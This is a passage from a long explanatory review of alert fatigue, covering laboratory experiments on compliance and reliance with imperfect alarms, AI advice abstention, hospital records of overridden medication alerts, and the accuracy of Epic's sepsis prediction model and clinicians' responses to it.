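An alarm also gives information when it is silent. In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, taking no precautions while it is silent. In theory, compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct. In the first hypothetical hospital above, 760 of the 770 patients without an alert did not have sepsis, so the NPV is about 99%. Nurses there could reasonably ignore many of the alerts and still trust the silence.

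Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are independent. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

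The false alarms reduced compliance. Students in that group took 1.69 seconds to answer a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still answered 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones. An override rate would not show this selectivity. By these figures, the students overrode about a third of all alarms, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were correct.

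Reliance fell too. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they kept looking at it. Their tracking error during the silent periods was roughly twice that of students with a perfect aid or no aid, and they were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. The groups had only about eight students each, but two other studies give the finding some support. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights and found that frequent false alarms drew attention to the raw gauges and away from other tasks. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that false alarms affected reliance as well as compliance, while missed events left compliance unchanged.

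Manzey and colleagues saw no such spillover, though they had not designed their experiments to detect it. One possible reason for the spillover is that a false alarm is obvious at once, while a missed event may go unnoticed, so false alarms can damage trust in the whole system. If this happens on a ward, an alert with many false alarms takes up nurses' attention even when it is silent, because they check patients just in case. The hospital's log would not show this, because it does not record those checks.

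### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

The students who ignored alarms in the chemical plant mostly had bad alarms, but *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people also abandon algorithms that are better than the alternative. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or to those of a human. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and chose it less often, even when they had watched it outperform the human. The researchers suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

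This result is a bigger problem than any of the alarm studies for the argument that disuse indicates misalignment. Many participants turned down the algorithm even though they wanted accurate forecasts, stood to earn money from them, and would have gotten better ones by using it.

However, in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A clinician who can adjust a risk score may therefore keep using it after an error that would otherwise have put her off, though her adjustments would not necessarily make the score more accurate.

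Other experiments have found the opposite tendency, known as algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This may be compatible with the 2015 result, which was about people who had already seen the algorithm make mistakes. Someone may welcome a new tool's advice and still stop using the tool after its first bad error. Expertise also seems to matter. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites research in which professional forecasters showed less algorithm appreciation than laypeople, and were less accurate as a result.

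### Withholding some of the advice

If too many messages wear people out, a tool could stay silent when it has little to add. The abstention experiment tested this idea with 455 people recruited online, who each made eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They never learned whether their answers were right. Every question had two good options, and the advice always recommended one of them. For roughly half the participants, the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle questions, chosen at random, and displayed "No advice available." The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when it judged that doing so would help. The other participants received advice every time.

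The researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, when everyone received advice again. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, the switch rate was 38.2% if the AI had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the rest, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Participants' reactions to abstention depended on how skilled they thought they were, not on their actual accuracy on the questions.

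Abstention seems to have prevented a decline among the self-rated experts. On questions they had first answered wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. With abstention, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The decline in the first group is only borderline significant and rests on few answers. If it is real, it is important for silent disuse because acceptance fell within 15 minutes even though none of the advice was wrong.

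The researchers attribute this to the effort of reconciling each recommendation with one's own view. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the researchers' analysis, lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Another possible cause is irritation in the group with constant advice, because on two questions the AI recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, although with so few experts the test could easily have missed one.

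Withholding advice also affects what people do on their own. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 hospital clinicians reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or some combination of these. They completed three cases without AI and then six with it. In those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the researchers hid the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". This design, called selective prediction, assumes that people will then decide as if there were no AI.

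The results below are for the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treating a condition the patient did not have) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (leaving a condition untreated) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions eliminated the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. The rate of these false negatives was practically the same whether the bad predictions were shown or hidden. The comparison with working without AI is weaker than the one between shown and hidden predictions, to which clinicians were randomly assigned. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may account for part of the difference.

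Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the AI's deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. False negatives rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession. A hospital that cuts its alerts to reduce fatigue could run into the same problem if staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

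### From the laboratory to the ward

These experiments were short. The clinicians' survey took about 20 minutes, and the 80 trials with the gauge took 40 minutes. In the chemical plant, students who could not check their alarms matched their responses more closely to the PPV as the session went on, so months with a poor alarm would probably make people ignore it more. Months of use might also teach them which alerts to take seriously.

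The participants also worked alone, so they could not leave an alarm to a colleague or hear from a colleague that the alarm was useless. Both probably make disuse more common on a ward. Several of the experiments included competing work, but only simple tasks that ended with the session. Patients' needs can pile up over a shift, and participants began ignoring alarms again after just one extra task was added, which suggests that this buildup matters a good deal.

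Real consequences should have the opposite effect. Students lost two points for letting a faulty container through, the same as for sending back a good one, whereas a missed case of sepsis can kill a patient. Clinicians therefore have much more reason to check. But they also find out less about their mistakes than the participants did. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial. In the chemical plant experiment, a buzzer marked each wrong decision during practice, and the students then saw the alarm's exact error rates.

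## Hospital records of overridden medication alerts

Prescribing software checks each drug order against the patient's record and warns about allergies, unsuitable doses and drugs that are dangerous together. It also logs each warning and what the prescriber did next, so researchers can study millions of decisions about real patients. The researchers who programmed the alarms in the chemical plant knew which ones were right, but with hospital warnings, someone has to read the patient's chart to find out.

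### How often prescribers override alerts

Prescribers override about four in five alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts of all kinds and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

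Hospitals also vary widely in how many alerts they generate. At the two Saudi hospitals where staff typed "CCCC" as a reason for overriding, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients and 38 for every 100 ordered for outpatients. Staff overrode 95% of the 4.4 million alerts. But an influential earlier review, cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that prescribers overrode.

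### What counts as an override

Some of the variation comes from how researchers define an override. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and found two incompatible ways of measuring acceptance, the opposite of an override. Some researchers counted only clicks inside the pop-up, such as "discard order". Others also searched the patient's chart for later changes. If a doctor dismisses a warning about the blood thinner warfarin and lowers the dose an hour later, she has overridden the alert by the first method but accepted it by the second. Three studies used both methods on their own data.

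| Study | Accepted, counting clicks | Accepted, counting later changes too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

Neither column gives the true effect of the alerts. Click counts leave out corrections that prescribers make later, and chart searches include changes they would have made without the alert.

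Chart review can also raise the measured override rate. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) studied a hospital in Seoul where alerts appear as a line of text under the order and don't block the screen. It counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged, and found a rate of 61.9%. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the charts behind 382 alerts in the same hospital's emergency department. It also counted as overrides the cases where the doctor changed or deleted the order but prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours, and the rate was 92.9%.

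The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed its alert database in the meantime. Comparing the log with the chart review in their own sample is more informative. According to the log, doctors had followed 182 of the 382 alerts, so an auditor who relied on it would have thought the tool was fairly well used. But the chart review found 355 overrides in total, so doctors had overridden at least 155 of those 182 alerts too.

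The reasons prescribers give also make it harder to tell whether an override means that the advice was ignored. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. Doctors who gave these reasons were saying they would follow the advice, even though they overrode the alert. Many probably didn't, since an American study that Hussain and colleagues cite found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) adds that some reasons leave the matter to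 another person, who often can't see the reason.

### Were the overrides right?

To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers usually assemble a small panel of doctors, pharmacists or nurses. The panel writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published research, and revises them until everyone agrees. Reviewers then read a sample of patients' charts to check, for example, whether the patient had taken the two drugs together before without trouble, or whether a blood test justified the dose.

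The override rate reveals little unless someone also judges whether the overrides were appropriate. In one of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts from outpatient prescribing in the United States. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and a panel that reviewed 600 of the overrides judged about 53% to be appropriate. If that sample was representative, roughly a quarter of all the alerts were overridden inappropriately. At a hypothetical hospital where prescribers overrode 80% of alerts and 90% of those overrides were appropriate, the figure would be only 8%, despite the higher override rate.

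The results for different types of alert are even more striking.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but overriding was nearly always the right decision for allergy alerts and the wrong one for kidney alerts. A hospital that used override rates to decide which alerts to remove would have treated the two types alike.

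Other hospitals got different results. In an intensive care unit that Poly and colleagues include, reviewers judged 87.5% of the overridden kidney alerts appropriate, and at the Saudi hospitals, drug allergy alerts were among those that staff most often overrode inappropriately. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Hospitals differ in their patients and software, and the review panels also use different criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, from the same three years as Nanji and colleagues' data. Its reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table above.

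This gap is even more surprising because the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. The reviewers judged that even these prescribers were right about two-thirds of the time, although the practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. The other 158 overrides were potentially serious, exposing patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels.

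Reviewers on the same panel tend to agree with one another. Researchers measure this with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Reviewers therefore applied their own panel's criteria consistently, but another panel could apply different criteria just as consistently.

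Reviewers agreed much less in Seoul, with a kappa of 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was appropriate. The first figure is less bad than it looks, because it corresponds to agreement on roughly 93% of alerts. The reviewers found only 7.3% of the alerts relevant, and two people who each pick 7.3% of alerts at random agree about 86.5% of the time. But the disagreements are still a problem, because there were about as many of them as there were relevant alerts.

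With that caution, the Seoul review offers rare data on selective response, or whether doctors follow the right alerts more often than the wrong ones. Doctors followed 13 of the 28 relevant alerts (46%). They wrongly followed only eight of the 354 irrelevant ones (about 2%), and the reviewers couldn't classify another six responses. Although doctors overrode more than nine in ten alerts, they evidently could tell useful alerts from useless ones much of the time, but they still missed over half of the useful ones. The selectivity may be somewhat inflated, because reviewers counted an alert as relevant only if it had helped the doctor with the prescription, so their verdict depended partly on what the doctor did.

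### Overload or desensitisation

Two explanations of alert fatigue predict different patterns in the logs. If clinicians are cognitively overloaded, with too much information to sort through, they should accept fewer alerts when their workload is heavier or when more of the alerts are uninformative. If repeated exposure to an alert desensitises them, they should accept a new alert often at first and less often over time. Cutting uninformative alerts would help overloaded clinicians, while changing how an alert looks might get desensitised ones to respond again.

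Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The main results for the reminders are below.

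| What they tested | How they measured it | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of work | Patients and visits per year | No association with acceptance |
| Complexity of work | Reminders per visit | Acceptance 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Complexity of work | Patients' other illnesses | Acceptance lower, but not significantly so after adjustment |
| Uninformative alerts | Share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient that year | Acceptance 10% lower for each five-point rise |
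| Desensitisation | Monthly acceptance of six new reminders | An early peak and fall for only one of the six |

If extra reminders really cause the lower acceptance, a clinician who received five per visit would accept fewer in total than one who received three. The number accepted is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of reminders per visit, and is highest when n is about three. The clinicians received a median of 3.2.

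However, the comparison is between clinicians, so something else about those who receive many reminders might explain the result. For repeated reminders, the causation could also run the other way, because a clinician who dismisses a reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit.

A simpler explanation, that clinicians sensibly skip repeats and treat other reminders as before, seems to account for only part of the fall in acceptance. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed its repeats 87.9% of the time. If they accepted all repeats at the remaining rate of 12.1%, and about a fifth of reminders overall, a five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats would by itself reduce acceptance by about 3%, well below the 10% reduction that Ancker and colleagues found.

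The drug alerts provided little test of either explanation because the typical clinician accepted almost none of them. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept one, but the rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology, in which case they would have learned more from the same alert.

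Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured patient characteristic, such as taking many drugs, accounts for this. Other work they cite supports the overload explanation more directly. In a review of warfarin alerts, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts arriving at the same time. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%.

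The test for desensitisation was weaker. It covered six reminders and 46 clinicians, and only one reminder showed the predicted fall in acceptance. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The clinicians were also receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. They may have grown used to reminders in general long before these six appeared, in which case acceptance would have been low from the first day, with little room to decline.

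### Override rates over time

Override rates have mostly risen gradually in studies that followed alerts for longer. Cha and colleagues tracked 2.7 million alerts to 993 doctors over the first 18 months of the Seoul hospital's new record system. Overrides began to increase across the hospital after about a year, and doctors' rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The study included only doctors who had prescribed in every month, so staff turnover can't explain the rise. Increases were larger among doctors who received more alerts, and larger among trainees and fellows than among professors. But the software was also issuing alerts more often by then, so the rise could be due to overload as easily as desensitisation.

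The fall was faster for an alert that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. According to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate dropped from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors might have grown tired of the alert, or they might have referred their most suitable patients early on.

Overrides of allergy alerts changed more slowly. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that they rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013 at two large academic medical centres. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) examined 342,338 opioid alerts from two Boston hospitals over the same decade. By the end of it, prescribers were overriding 89.7% of these alerts. Of the recorded reactions, 38.2% were side effects such as an upset stomach, which don't involve the immune system.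 If records of such side effects accumulated over the years, the alerts became less useful, and prescribers were right to follow fewer of them.

Most of these changes are small compared with the initial override rates. Prescribers were already overriding more than four in five allergy alerts in 2004. A hospital that looks only for a sudden drop in use could therefore miss disuse that began before monitoring started.

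### Defining and measuring alert fatigue

The drug allergy review quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a decline in doctors' response to a type of alert after repeated exposure. By that definition, Ancker's clinicians weren't fatigued by the new reminders, and nobody could tell whether they were fatigued by the drug alerts, because their response was already too low to decline further.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for the definitions of alert fatigue that researchers use, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it was present. They expected to find these in systematic reviews, which have to define what they are reviewing. Only one of the 22 reviews they included had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. The others reported figures related to alerts but not what those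 figures implied about fatigue. Of the 22 reviews, twelve reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate, ten the acceptance rate, and only three whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that using the override rate as a stand-in for alert fatigue can lead hospitals to the wrong remedy. They cite Nanji and colleagues' study, in which override rates varied widely between types of alert. If prescribers were tired of alerts in general, the rates should have been similar. Interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, so prescribers may have underestimated those alerts in particular. Making the alerts more selective might do little to correct that and could suppress warnings that patients need. Showing more clearly how dangerous each interaction is might help more.

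Ray and colleagues propose their own measure of alert fatigue, which is a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. An appropriate response can be an acceptance or a justified override, so prescribers who rightly dismiss bad alerts don't count as fatigued. Requiring the fall to last guards against mistaking a busy season for fatigue. They present this as a hypothesis and suggest testing whether such falls coincide with more alerts, less relevant alerts, and signs of overload or distrust.

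The measure can fail to detect disuse when most alerts are irrelevant, as they were in the Seoul data. The doctors there responded appropriately to 92.4% of alerts. If they had overridden every alert without reading it, they would have been right about the 354 irrelevant alerts and wrong about the 28 relevant ones, and their rate would have risen slightly, to 92.7%. A hospital could avoid this by tracking the relevant alerts separately, where the rate would have dropped from 46% to zero, but reviewers would have to read a great many charts to find enough of them. The measure would also miss the disuse of an alert that prescribers had ignored from its first day.

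A drop in appropriate responses doesn't show what prescribers experience, either. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) and concluded that alert fatigue is a continuum. Some doctors no longer noticed alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it, often without feeling fatigued, and some said an alert they closed quickly had still prompted a useful thought. Others were worn out by reading alerts carefully, though their records might look very good.

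One doctor reported not relying on the alerts because they were so ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A behavioural measure might still rank this doctor among the most fatigued. Newton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting clinicians' own reports alongside objective measures. A hospital needs data on responses to relevant alerts to know whether its alerts still protect patients, and it has to ask clinicians to find out why those responses are poor.

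### Removing, redirecting and softening alerts

If useless alerts make clinicians pay less attention to useful ones, removing them should improve the response to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. Suppose pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they never accept. They now accept 70 of 500, so the override rate falls from 93% to 86%. To show that attention improved, a hospital would have to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the change.

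Sending alerts to someone other than the prescriber has had better results, although the evidence has a similar flaw. Hussain and colleagues compared 15 studies of pop-ups that interrupted the prescriber with seven studies of alternatives, mostly systems that alerted a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber. Prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups and 62% of the advice from the alternatives. Ranking alerts by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections, and requiring a reason for each override did not appear to help. Pharmacists may have been more persuasive because they were more polite, but they also took on the work of filtering out irrelevant alerts, so the advice that reached prescribers was better.

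Making alerts less intrusive doesn't make them more relevant. The Seoul hospital's alerts never blocked the screen, but doctors still overrode more of them after a year, and the chart review found that few were worth following.

Replacing an alert with a different kind of help can work better, as the University of Rochester's hospitals found with an alert that wasn't about medication. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes a pop-up that told staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID. It fired about 8,200 times a week, yet only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right precautions ordered. The hospitals changed it in three steps:

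1. They added a button for staff who were not on the patient's care team. The number of alerts went up, because the button closed the alert without suppressing it, so it fired again.
2. They required two symptoms instead of one to trigger the alert. The number of alerts fell, but so did the share of patients with the right precautions, to 14%.
3. In emergency and inpatient areas, they removed the pop-up. When a doctor ordered a COVID test for a patient with symptoms, the software now added the precautions to the order automatically. Alerts fell to about 1,450 a week, and the share of patients with the right precautions rose to 61%.

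The second step was a success if judged by the number of alerts alone, which shows why hospitals need more than that number to judge a change. The third step succeeded because the precautions were already in the order, so doctors no longer had to notice anything. There was no control group and the pandemic was changing at the same time, but the jump came immediately after the change.

The best evidence for cutting medication alerts is a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. According to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, the units gave patients 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software warned only about those combinations. The trial measured the drugs patients received, so a change in the mix of alerts can't have produced this result, though it could have produced the one at the children's hospital.

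### Did patients come to less harm?

Few studies have measured harm to patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of the 44 studies they reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. Five studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at adverse drug events, and in these, inappropriate overrides were associated with more such events. Some of the dismissed alerts could therefore have prevented harm.

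Controlled studies have not shown that having the alerts prevents harm overall. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimated reduction in the odds of these interactions was 14%, and the data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. About one patient in 1,000 died, which was too few to determine whether the alerts affected deaths.

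A five-year study in Australia compared hospitals that switched drug interaction alerts on with hospitals that left them off. Melissa Baysari, who led the study, told Australian Pharmacist in *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that the alerts didn't reduce clinically relevant interactions or harm to patients. She advises hospitals not to turn on such alerts unless they have smarter technology to select which ones to show.

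These results are consistent with two explanations. Prescribers may ignore interaction alerts because the alerts do little for their patients, or the alerts may contain valuable warnings that prevent nothing because prescribers no longer read them. The intensive care trial suggests that the second explanation is partly true. Once the other alerts were removed, the high-risk warnings could change what patients received, although even then the reduction was modest.

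Hospitals have been slow to act on this. Baysari's team had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they worked as a safety net. She thinks adding more alerts shifts responsibility to the clinician, who has to work out which ones matter and takes the blame if an ignored alert was right.

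## Sepsis prediction in use: accuracy, alert load and clinicians' response

A sepsis prediction is easier to check than a medication alert. Hospital data show whether the patient went on to meet the criteria for sepsis, whereas reviewers have to read patients' charts to decide whether a medication alert was right. Researchers have checked sepsis predictions for hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, but they have done much less research on how staff respond to the alerts. Many studies have tested the accuracy of Epic's model, the best known, but few have reported how clinicians respond to it. The fullest data on response come from a different system, at Johns Hopkins.

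### Epic's first model and the Michigan study

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, they tested the model on about 38,500 hospital stays from late 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

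At Michigan's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. If they had checked again every time the score crossed the threshold, they would have needed 109 checks to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

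The same article reports how often clinicians gave antibiotics in time, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Its figures allow a rough comparison between the model and the clinicians.

| Patients with sepsis | Antibiotics in time | Antibiotics late or never | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model flagged | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model did not flag | about 1,025 | about 685 | 1,709 |
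| Total | about 1,685 | about 870 | 2,552 |

The model flagged 39% of the patients whom clinicians treated in time, but only 21% of those they treated late or not at all, whom an alert could have helped most. The 183 patients it flagged in this second group made up about 2.6% of everyone it flagged, or one in 38. In the hypothetical hospital used earlier to calculate new information, where staff were right to ignore the alert, the share was one in 18.

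These figures measure how useful the alerts would have been, not how staff responded to them, because the study left out hospital stays in which staff could have received an alert (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said Michigan's threshold was low, suitable for "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net" but not for ward doctors and nurses. But the threshold was within the range Epic recommended. A higher one would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have missed more cases than the 67% missed at Michigan's threshold. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUC.

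Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's argument that the model is meant to find hard-to-recognise patients whom staff might otherwise miss. Finding such patients is the right test of the model, but the 183 who best fit that description were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

Epic made a better argument in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, where it said its model flagged 27% fewer patients than common scores such as SIRS, the set of inflammation signs behind Penn State's alert. A hospital that rejected the model might well have returned to one of those scores and received more alerts.

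Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Evidence of this kind is weak. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that they know of only one published study linking an alert based on Epic's model to fewer deaths. It compared patients before and after the alert began, and Dutta and colleagues warn that staff watching for sepsis will diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

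Part of the gap between Epic's accuracy figures and Michigan's comes from how each side defined sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. He also said that Epic dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

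### The pause in April 2020

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the study appeared, because nurses reported too many of them. Its first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says the nurses described alerts "at levels that felt untenable".

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alert counts were consistent with the nurses' account. They counted at most one alert per patient per day at hospitals in four health systems.

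| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Cancelling routine operations had removed many of the healthier patients, which would raise the share of patients with an alert but not the total number of alerts. The total rose because of how ill the new patients were, and two weeks later it had reached 1,504 a day.

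The researchers did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

Nurses at Michigan complained openly about the alerts, and the hospital responded with a formal, dated decision to pause the model. The pause is therefore not a case of silent disuse, although it is sometimes described as a story of alert fatigue. In Hirschman's terms, the nurses used voice rather than exit. The circumstances probably made complaining easier than usual. The increase in alerts was sudden, so nurses could compare it with the month before, and it affected many of them at once. The hospital also had a committee, headed by Singh, that oversaw such models. Nobody has a similar occasion to complain about an alert that has been wrong at the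 same rate for years.

The count also doesn't record how staff at the other hospitals reacted. They may have complained too, or they may just have closed more alert windows. Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used the first version until it moved to the second in late 2024.

### Alerts that repeat what clinicians suspect

Kamran and colleagues tested whether Epic's first model could identify sepsis before clinicians suspected it, using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time. The strictest calculation used only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they took as signs that someone suspected sepsis.

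| Scores included | AUC | PPV | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

By the strictest test, patients the model flagged were no more likely to have sepsis than patients overall, about 4.9% of whom had it.

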